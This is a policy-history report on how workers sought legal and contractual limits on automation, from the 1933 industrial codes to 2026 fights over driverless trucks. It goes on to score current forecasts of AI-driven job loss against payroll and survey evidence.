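The broadest national limits on machinery came in 1933. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, passed that June, each industry drew up a code of fair competition, which had the force of law once President Franklin Roosevelt approved it. The first code, for cotton textiles, limited mills to running their machinery for two 40-hour shifts a week. A mill also needed a government certificate to add machines, though not to replace old ones. Dozens of other codes limited machine hours or new capacity.

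Mill owners supported these limits mainly because overproduction had pushed prices down. Workers objected more to the "stretch-out", in which a mill made each weaver tend more looms. The code did little about it, and in September 1934 some 400,000 textile workers went on strike. They went back after three weeks with little more than a temporary freeze on workloads. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the whole system of codes. A 1932 forecast of legal limits on machinery would have proved correct, but the limits lasted 22 months and helped employers more than the workers who feared machines.

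In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming proposed taxing firms that used little labor relative to their output and rewarding those that used a lot. Congress did not pass the proposal, and war production soon made workers scarce.

### Retraining and guaranteed income

In February 1962 President Kennedy said that the main domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men. The next month he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid to retrain workers whose skills were out of date. The act was the main federal response to the automation scare, and it did not limit what machines employers could install.

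Unemployment fell soon afterward, and the program shifted to young people and the long-term poor, most of whom had not lost jobs to machines. Nearly two million people had enrolled by the time Congress replaced it in 1973. Another 1962 law, the Trade Expansion Act, offered help to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Its conditions were so strict that the government approved no petition from workers until 1969.

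When Congress did intervene over a specific job, it took the employers' side. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but union contracts still required a fireman on many trains. The unions argued that a second person keeping lookout made trains safer. In 1963, with a national rail strike about to begin, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads phase out most firemen's jobs on freight trains. The unions had many members and a safety argument, but Congress would not allow a strike that would do so much damage.

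In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee forecast mass unemployment from automation and demanded a guaranteed income. The forecast did not come true, but a guaranteed income later got partway through Congress. More than a thousand economists endorsed some form of it in 1968, and in 1969 President Nixon proposed one that started at $1,600 a year for a family of four. The House of Representatives passed his plan twice, but the Senate never did. In 1972 Congress instead guaranteed a minimum income to people who were elderly, blind or disabled. Nixon wanted to reform welfare, and his plan had little to do with automation, which was the committee's reason for demanding a guaranteed income.

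### Bills against offshoring

New Jersey was the first state to try to restrict offshoring by law. A contractor that answered calls from the state's food stamp recipients had moved the work to India, and in 2002 State Senator Shirley Turner proposed that only people in the United States be allowed to work on state contracts. The state Senate approved the proposal 40 to 0, but a version did not become law until May 2005.

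Legislators elsewhere copied the idea. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that opposed such bills, counted more than 200 of them in about 40 states in 2004. Around five became law, or 2 to 3 percent, whereas state legislatures usually enact roughly a fifth of all bills. Legislators introduced more than 100 others in early 2005. California Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed several such bills.

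Even the successful bills did little to keep jobs in the country. Most covered only a state's own contracts, because the US Constitution leaves foreign trade to Congress. If all 200 had passed, an insurance company could still have moved its claims office to India. In January 2004, Congress restricted the offshoring of some government work for a year. In March, the Senate voted 70 to 26 for a broader limit on federal contracts, but it was not in the final bill.

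Much of the political interest in outsourcing came from the 2004 election. Mankiw and Swagel found that mentions of outsourcing in four major newspapers rose from about 20 a month in 2002 and early 2003 to about 50 a month by the end of 2003. Mentions jumped after Mankiw defended outsourcing in February 2004 and again just before the November election. Senator John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, ran advertisements about outsourcing in Ohio and proposed ending tax breaks that he said encouraged firms to move jobs abroad. Kerry lost, and press interest subsided, though it stayed above its level of two years earlier.

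### Blinder's political forecast

In 2007, when most of the state bills had already failed, Blinder predicted that offshoring might become "the biggest political issue in economics" over the next generation. He expected it to hurt millions of people, many of them accountants, lawyers, editors and other professionals who had never faced cheap foreign competition. He thought these professionals could become a powerful force against free trade because they were better educated, more articulate and probably more politically active than factory workers.

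Blinder supported free trade and feared this outcome. He also thought protectionism would fail, because the Coast Guard can't stop electronic files the way it can stop ships. He wanted better support for displaced workers, partly to keep them from turning against open trade.

Blinder's forecast was mainly conditional. He asked readers to imagine the reaction if, say, another 10 million jobs moved abroad, and office jobs did not move on anything like that scale. That accountants did not revolt therefore does not show that they would have accepted losing their jobs. His broader claim, that trade would become a leading political issue, was right. But the voters who moved toward protectionist candidates lived mostly in factory areas, and college graduates generally remained more favorable to trade than other Americans.

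Blinder had good reason to expect more political backlash from professionals, because they are educated and politically active. He gave less weight to geography. Factory closures in a furniture town can change how its congressional district votes, but programmers who lose work to India are scattered across cities where they make up a small share of voters.

### The robot tax and the tariffs

Workers who lost jobs to robots got no protection comparable to a tariff. In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that a robot doing a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker. The same month, the European Parliament approved a report on robots by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, but without her draft's suggestion to consider such a tax. A member of San Francisco's board of supervisors campaigned for a robot tax in California, but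 no law followed.

Supporters argued that the robot tax would replace lost payroll taxes and give workers more time to adjust. Opponents said it would slow productivity growth. The law would also have been hard to write, since lawmakers would have had to decide whether a cash machine or a payroll program counts as a robot.

South Korea came closest to taxing robots in 2017, when its government moved to reduce a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller. The United States, by contrast, passed a tax law in December 2017 that let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment, including robots, in the year they bought it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that this cut the effective tax rate on equipment and software to about 5 percent,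 compared with more than 25 percent for labor.

Months later, in March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, and from July he taxed a growing list of Chinese goods. The average US tariff on imports from China rose from about 3 percent to 19 percent by early 2020. President Biden kept most of these tariffs and raised some, and Trump added much broader ones in 2025.

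Existing laws let Trump impose the 2018 tariffs without a vote in Congress, but no similar law let a president tax robots. He imposed the steel and aluminum tariffs under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the same law that had promised help to displaced workers, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He imposed the tariffs on Chinese goods under a 1974 law against unfair foreign trade practices.

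The tariffs came too late to prevent the job losses, since Chinese competition had leveled off around 2010. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the newly protected industries. Retaliation by other countries eliminated some jobs, mainly in farming. Still, people in places the tariffs protected became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. So a forecast that voters would demand protection can be right even if the protection saves no jobs.

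### A human in the truck

Driverless trucks are the best test of whether workers can get a technology restricted before it is in use, because unions began lobbying years before any truck carried freight without a driver. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set national rules for self-driving vehicles and stopped states from writing their own rules on design and performance. The bill and a similar one in the Senate covered only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. At a Senate hearing that month, the American Trucking Associations asked for trucks to be included. Ken Hall of the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, argued for leaving them out to protect safety and jobs.

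The Teamsters got what they wanted, but it had no effect because the Senate never voted on its bill and neither bill became law. States could still admit driverless trucks. Texas had passed a law in 2017 allowing vehicles with no human on board, and Aurora launched its driverless trucks there in 2025.

In California, the motor vehicle department's rules for self-driving vehicles had long excluded heavy trucks. The Teamsters wanted a stronger guarantee in case the department changed them. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds, by 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law gave the department enough authority, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The 2023 votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a forecaster looking only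 at them would have expected the bill to become law, but California legislators have not overridden any governor since about 1980.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed its rules on April 28, 2026, so that companies can now seek permits to test driverless heavy trucks and to put them into service (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). The Teamsters sued on August 5, asking a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users.

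A procedural case helps the union because it does not have to prove that the trucks are dangerous. But if the union wins on those grounds, the department could do the missing study and adopt much the same rules again, so the suit could delay the trucks without permanently banning them.

*The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's claim that the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. That is about a fifth of all American heavy-truck drivers and more than the 294,000 jobs that Viscelli considered at risk in the whole country, so the union must be counting other kinds of work as well.

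The suit did not stop testing. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits within days, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). Kodiak was soon running a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Popa notes that the permits are narrow. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and trucks may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless on a direct route between destinations. No trucker has lost a job to these tests, since each truck still needs a driver.

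No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the dispute to test the next governor, who will have to choose between organized labor and a technology industry priority. Newsom, whose vetoes blocked the human-operator bills, leaves office in January 2027. The bills could become law under a new governor even if public opinion doesn't change.

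R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) accuses the California union of obstruction and contrasts this with the union's history of adapting to new technology. The Teamsters take their name from the drivers of horse teams, and the union survived the arrival of trucks. But horse drivers could learn to drive trucks, while driverless trucks leave fewer driving jobs to move into.

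### Other states

Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that conflict over autonomous trucks is growing as companies expand their deployment and states make rules in the absence of federal ones. In 2025, legislators in states including Massachusetts and Texas proposed requiring a human operator.

In 2024, Kentucky passed a law that legalized self-driving vehicles but required a human driver in those over 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026. Governor Andy Beshear vetoed the law because he thought it did too little for safety, and the legislature overrode him. The restriction seems to have been a concession to get self-driving vehicles legalized. It ended just as Aurora was launching its new trucks in Texas, so it probably replaced few if any driverless trips with human ones.

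A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorization for driverless commercial vehicles. The requirement slightly resembles the permit system that the International Transport Forum recommended in 2017. But the forum wanted permits to control how fast drivers lost work, while the permits in Texas and California are mainly about safety, and neither state limits the number of trucks to protect jobs.

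### Warning triangles

Opponents could also use an old federal rule to slow driverless trucks. When a truck stops on or beside a highway, its driver must set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes, which is impossible with nobody on board. Aurora and Waymo, a self-driving company that then had a truck program, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to let driverless trucks use flashing lights on the cab instead.

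The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused the request in December 2024. Its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) reports that 25 public comments supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Truck makers, haulage firms and technology companies supported it, while transport unions and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposed it.

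By law, the agency can grant an exemption only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as the original rule. Job losses are irrelevant to that test, so the unions argued only about safety. The Amalgamated Transit Union, for example, pointed out that nobody had shown how the lights would work around blind corners, in a fire or on a truck lying on its side.

The companies had some evidence for the lights. Waymo paid for a closed-track test with 48 drivers, who preferred the lights to the triangles. Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Similar proportions of drivers responded to the lights and the triangles, at similar distances. Neither report described the weather. The agency objected mainly to the breadth of the request, which would have let the companies choose the design and position of the lights and would have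 exempted every company operating such trucks anywhere in the country.

The refusal did not ban driverless trucks. Although the companies had told the agency that other ways of following the rule would be needlessly expensive, Aurora started its Texas service about four months after the refusal.

The agency then changed course in stages. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) gave Aurora a three-month waiver from October 10, 2025, which the agency would reissue unless it found a problem. In April, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) requested comments on Aurora's new application for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements (Effective July 10)* (2026) was the last waiver and ran until October 9, 2026.

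The exemption (Federal Register document 2026-20734) took effect two days before that waiver expired and lasts until October 7, 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the exemption's conditions. The lights must face forward and backward, meet a brightness standard, have backup power and come on within five minutes. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain accidents. The owner-operators' association still questioned the safety of the lights, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

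The agency may have reversed its decision because it received a better application, since the new conditions answer its complaint that the first proposal was too vague. But other companies can also use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the conditions, and the agency had refused the 2024 request partly because it was too broad. The reversal may also have been political, as the Trump administration had taken over in the meantime and was friendlier to the industry. Probably both mattered. Either way, the agency's safety objections gave companies specific problems to solve, whereas an objection about jobs would have had no legal force.

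### Dockworkers' contracts

Dockworkers have won stricter limits on automation than truck drivers have, and they did it through bargaining rather than legislation. When shipping companies began to replace loose cargo with containers, the West Coast union and its employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. The union agreed to let employers use new equipment almost without restriction. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

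The agreement protected the workers of 1960 much better than it protected their jobs. As older dockworkers retired, ports needed far fewer replacements. People who would have joined the trade in 1975 had no vote on the agreement and got nothing from the fund.

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has instead tried to keep the machines out. Its 2018 contract barred fully automated terminals. In October 2024 about 45,000 of its members went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas and won a pay rise of about 62 percent over six years. Automation was the main issue left to settle. Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side in December. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps the ban on full automation until September 2030. Employers can add some semi-automated cranes but must hire workers along with them.

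Employers may have given up less in this concession than it seems. In a 2021 study, the International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If automation becomes clearly cheaper by 2030, employers will have more to gain from it when the union has to bargain for the ban again.

Truck drivers would find this hard to copy. A few thousand dockworkers can close a port, and ships have few other places to unload. Most long-haul drivers do not belong to a union, and a shipper whose drivers strike can call another company.

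### Why some restrictions lasted

Restrictions did best when supporters could keep or impose them without a new law:

| Restriction | What its supporters needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State offshoring bills, 2004 | New laws | About 5 of more than 200 passed |
| Robot tax, 2017 | A new law | None passed in the US or the European Parliament |
| Human operator in California trucks | A new law | Newsom vetoed two bills |
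| California's exclusion of heavy trucks | The department to leave its rules alone | Lasted until April 2026 |
| Federal warning triangles | The agency to refuse an exemption | Kept in full until October 2025 |
| Tariffs, 2018 | A president to use existing laws | Took effect within months |
| Ban on fully automated East Coast ports | The employers' agreement | In force until 2030 |

In most states, a new law must pass two legislative chambers and then get past a governor. Each is a veto point, where one opponent can stop a proposal. Veto points usually helped employers by blocking new restrictions, but they can help workers when a restriction already exists. For years, the Teamsters did not need a new law to keep driverless heavy trucks off California's roads, because the trucks were barred unless the Department of Motor Vehicles acted to allow them.

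Organized workers mattered but could not win alone. The Teamsters helped get trucks excluded from two federal bills and helped get a human-operator requirement through California's legislature twice. Unorganized drivers could hardly have done this, but even the Teamsters did not get a law. The dockworkers' union had fewer members but needed agreement only from employers, whom it could hurt directly. The railroad firemen could also hurt their employers, but Congress took the decision away from both sides.

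A safety argument helped mostly because agencies must consider safety. The steel tariffs relied on a national security argument in much the same way. Such arguments are vulnerable as a defense of jobs because better evidence can defeat them. Safety is the strongest legal argument against driverless trucks, but it will favor them if they prove safer than human drivers.

The dockworkers benefited from acting before their jobs disappeared, while they could still strike. Factory workers got tariffs only after millions of jobs had gone, and the tariffs did not bring the jobs back. The truck drivers' union began lobbying eight years before Aurora's launch, but acting early was not enough.

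These few well-known cases, nearly all American, are not enough to measure each factor's separate effect. They are also weak evidence of how much restrictions slowed automation. California's rules kept driverless trucks out of the most populous state, but in Texas, where the law allowed them, prototype parts and testing still held companies back. Adoption in trucking (*d* in the employment formula) would have been close to zero by late 2026 even without union lobbying.

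## What the record implies for forecasts of AI job loss

Few of the restrictions that workers sought became law, so forecasts of job loss from AI depend mainly on what AI can do, how widely employers use it and how much demand grows. Several current forecasts have dates and numbers, and the first deadlines are in 2027 and 2030.

### Current forecasts and when they can be scored

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025) reports his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That window closes in May 2030. The word "could" gives no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast, and no government agency counts entry-level white-collar jobs.

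The unemployment figure is easier to check. About 170 million Americans have a job or are looking for one, so a rise from 4 to 10 percent would put some 10 million more people out of work. But reaching 10 percent would not prove Amodei right, because unemployment has reached that level three times since the late 1940s (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), and automation caused none of those episodes. Roughly 20 percent of the five-year periods since the late 1940s include at least one of them.

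Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. In July his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the past and the period covered by Amodei's forecast has more than three years left.

Economists expect much less disruption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with an excellent forecasting record ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 61.0 percent at the start of 2030. Most of that decline has little to do with AI, because the same economists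 expected 61.5 percent even if AI progressed slowly.

The survey also described a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this an average probability of 14 percent and expected a labor force participation rate of about 59 percent if it happened. The forecast unemployment rate was still only 6 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Nobody can score these conditional forecasts unless AI progresses that fast.

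Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts from volunteers and a few paid professionals on a public website. On December 5, 2026, its median forecast was that US employment would be 0.9 percent lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 2.2 percent lower in 2035. The middle half of the combined forecast for 2035 ran from a loss of 11 percent to a gain of 5 percent. By contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035.

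Metaculus attributes the difference mainly to AI and treats the Bureau's projection as a baseline with little or no AI. But in its own forecasts, further AI progress accounts for only about 3 points of the gap of nearly 6, because forecasters expect employment to grow by 0.7 percent by 2035 if AI stops improving. The rest must come from other causes, such as the spread of today's AI or different assumptions about population. The forecasts have also become milder. In the first round, in spring 2026, Metaculus reported an expected loss of 17.2 percent by 2035 in the most exposed occupations. By December, the three occupations with the worst forecasts averaged a loss of about 10 percent, though the mix of forecasters may have changed.

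Software development will be a good test of the two forecasts. Metaculus forecasters expect the number of developers to fall by 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 15.8 percent from 2024 to 2034.

Some economists expect AI to have hardly any effect. According to Karger and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. He reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value or beyond what it could yet do reliably. In June 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was still asking "where is the AI jobs crisis?", according to Fortune (2026), which is a fair question about the present but not a forecast. In a survey sponsored by Indeed Hiring Lab, more than 100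 US economists and labor market experts largely agreed that unemployment would stay fairly low in the near term but disagreed about AI.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, jobs | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030, given an agreed definition |
| Amodei, unemployment | May 2025 | Could reach 10–20% | By May 2030 |
| Median economist | Winter 2025–26 | 61.0% participation | Start of 2030 |
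| Median economist, rapid AI progress | Winter 2025–26 | About 59% participation | Start of 2030, if progress is rapid |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Employment down 0.9%, then 2.2% | After the official counts for 2030 and 2035 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | Mid-2030s, but only if he is far too low |

A productivity boom would show that Acemoglu's forecast was wrong, but a decade of ordinary growth would not confirm it, because productivity growth normally varies by far more than 0.07 points from year to year.

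### How often occupations halve

An occupation that loses half its jobs in five years is shrinking at a rate of 75 percent a decade (0.5 × 0.5 leaves 25 percent). Between 1999 and 2018, only 3 percent of US occupations, with 1 percent of the jobs, shrank at a rate of at least 50 percent a decade. Telephone operators lost 90 percent of their jobs over those 19 years, or about 70 percent a decade, which is still slower than halving every five years.

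Some occupations collapse faster than 19-year averages suggest. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51 percent from 2019 to 2024, according to the Chicago Fed team's figures. One Metaculus forecaster says the number of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, which is consistent with the Bureau's figures. But these were small occupations, and digital cameras had made film nearly obsolete. For a large occupation such as accounting, a reasonable probability of halving by 2030 is perhaps 1 or 2 percent, before accounting for any effects specific to AI.

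This check is a much weaker test of Amodei's forecast, because entry-level jobs are the first step in many occupations rather than a single occupation, and people are promoted out of them within a few years. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 accountants, including 100 juniors. Each year 50 accountants retire, and the firm promotes 50 juniors and hires 50 new ones. If it cuts hiring to 25 a year, after two years it has 50 juniors and 950 accountants in total. Half of its entry-level jobs have gone without any layoffs, but its accounting workforce has shrunk by only 5 percent.

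If accounting firms shrank by hiring fewer young people, as German manufacturers did when they adopted robots, official statistics would show an ordinary decline in accounting. The occupational record gives good reason to doubt that accounting will collapse, but it doesn't show how often entry-level jobs halve, so it gives little reason to dismiss what Amodei said about new graduates.

### Why the record could mislead

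AI also differs from most earlier machines in affecting many occupations at once, which could make past job losses a poor guide. In the past, growing occupations added far more jobs than shrinking ones lost, so a typist whose job disappeared could often find other office work. If AI can do much of the work in the growing occupations too, fewer of them will need more workers.

Base rates for single occupations can't measure the danger that many occupations will shrink at once. Suppose each of ten occupations has a 3 percent chance of losing half its jobs in a decade. If the causes are unrelated, as they mostly were for telemarketers and photo processors, the chance that all ten lose half their jobs together is practically zero. If one technology could cause all ten losses, the chance might be close to 3 percent. The expected number of jobs lost is the same in both cases, but only the second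 includes a realistic chance of mass unemployment.

AI is also improving fast enough to undermine the usual advice to retrain. A handloom weaver's children had decades to find other trades, but someone who spends two years learning a new office job may find that AI can by then do much of it too. One Metaculus forecaster expects technological unemployment to rise because of "AI advances outrunning the pace at which we find new uses of labor". People made the same prediction about computers, but computers in 1980 could not learn the new clerical tasks they helped create.

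Finally, employers can start using AI without buying much equipment. Self-driving trucks have spread slowly partly because somebody has to build each one, but most office workers already have everything they need to use a chatbot. By May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, 15 percent of US workers used AI every day, and the median Metaculus forecast for 2030 is 52 percent.

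These arguments justify giving extreme outcomes more weight than the historical record alone would. The argument about equipment is the weakest, because AI companies still need chips, power and data centers, all of which economists in Karger and colleagues' survey listed as limits on growth. Firms also have to reorganize before they can replace workers. Another Metaculus forecaster expects this to happen largely through new companies built around AI, which would take several years to displace existing ones. Office computers also spread across many occupations at once, yet total employment kept growing.

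### Faster AI progress without faster job loss

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

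Some forecasts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

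Forecasters also underestimated sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's headline is a little too strong. He chose which forecasts to score, and the forecasts in the survey that Epoch AI examined were much more accurate. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, whereas Todd's forecast for a year later was far too low. But the survey's larger errors were also underestimates, as Todd describes. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent.

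On jobs, the cautious forecasters were right. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on employment by now, and there has been none. The employment formula shows how someone can expect too little from the technology and too much job loss. Consider an invented forecast for one occupation:

| | AI can do (*a*) | In use (*d*) | Demand growth (*g*) | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
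| Forecast | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −15% |
| Outcome | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5% | −1% |

AI could do twice as much of the work as the forecaster had expected, yet the job loss was less than a tenth of the forecast. The forecaster had assumed that employers would quickly use AI for whatever it could do, and had ignored growth in demand.

Actual adoption is still low, although forecasters underestimated it too. Most of the forecasters Todd checked expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Assisting with a task is also different from doing it. Revenue is even harder to translate into job losses. At $100,000 a worker, $100 billion would pay a million people. But a firm that spends $10,000 on AI to do a $100,000 job cuts ten times as many jobs per dollar, and a firm that buys AI to help its existing staff cuts none.

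Todd's results do suggest that economists should have given rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance. Suppose the right figure is 50 percent, and the extra 36 points come from the slow scenario. The economists' participation forecasts for those two scenarios differ by 2.2 points, so their overall forecast for 2030 would fall by

0.36 × 2.2 = 0.8 points

That is about two million people, a serious loss but far short of mass unemployment. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. For the rapid scenario in 2030, economists' combined forecasts of participation ran from 53 to 64 percent, excluding the highest and lowest tenths. Because that range already assumes rapid progress, better forecasts of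 AI test scores would not narrow it.

Company leaders' good record of predicting AI capabilities therefore gives only limited support to Amodei's warning about jobs. Todd found that what leaders expected within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. If Amodei's five-year forecast slipped by the same proportion, the job losses would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But Todd's finding comes from predictions about AI capabilities, and Amodei is also predicting how employers and customers will behave.

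### What has happened to jobs since 2022

The best evidence of an effect concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, mostly using scores from "GPTs are GPTs".

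They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs:

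0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or 19 percent below

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than others. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's AI, Claude, do tasks for them, and did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were responsible.

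The gap may have other causes. Critics blamed interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and remote work, according to Fortune. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for remote work. Differences in education are a more serious problem for their case. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is small enough to be due to chance.

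A weak market for graduates could therefore explain much of the gap. But AI is especially good at what graduates learn from books, so accounting for education may also remove part of AI's effect from the estimate. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they do not regard any single study as definitive.

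SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies have found reduced hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Danish research described by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. This counts against AI as the cause, unless firms were hiring less because they expected to adopt it soon.

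Unemployment among recent college graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, although Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest unemployment rate in years. Using the government's household survey for June, July and August, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the rate was not unusually high for the summer and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

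This doesn't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a hotel job is employed, so doesn't raise the unemployment rate. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent because employment in jobs less exposed to AI grew. The household survey is also much smaller, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. An early test comes in 2027, when Metaculus forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates to reach 7.9 percent. They expect 9.5 percent in 2030.

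Broad measures also show little change. Researchers from Yale's Budget Lab, writing for the think tank Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed largely stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change for them would hardly show in a measure that covers all workers.

### Adjusting Amodei's forecast

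The payroll data and the employment formula allow a rough adjustment of Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear by May 2030. Workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations can stand in for entry-level office workers. The adjustment starts from November 2022, which favors Amodei because it includes losses from before his forecast.

A reasonable range for *a*, the share of the work that AI can do, is 0.5 to 0.9. Anthropic's estimate that language models could speed up 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks implies about 0.5 if each task still takes half the human time. The range goes higher because AI has improved a great deal since the studies behind that estimate. For *d*, the share of that work where AI is in use, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for daily AI use in 2030 runs from 38 to 65 percent. Daily use is only a stand-in for *d*,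 because many daily users give AI just a few tasks, while office workers probably use it more than the average worker does. The range for *g*, growth in demand, is 0 to 20 percent. The upper end applies if young people's employment in less exposed jobs keeps growing at its recent pace.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *g* | Calculation | Change in entry-level office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.38 | 20% | 1.2 × 0.81 | −3% |
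| Middle | 0.7 | 0.52 | 10% | 1.1 × 0.64 | −30% |
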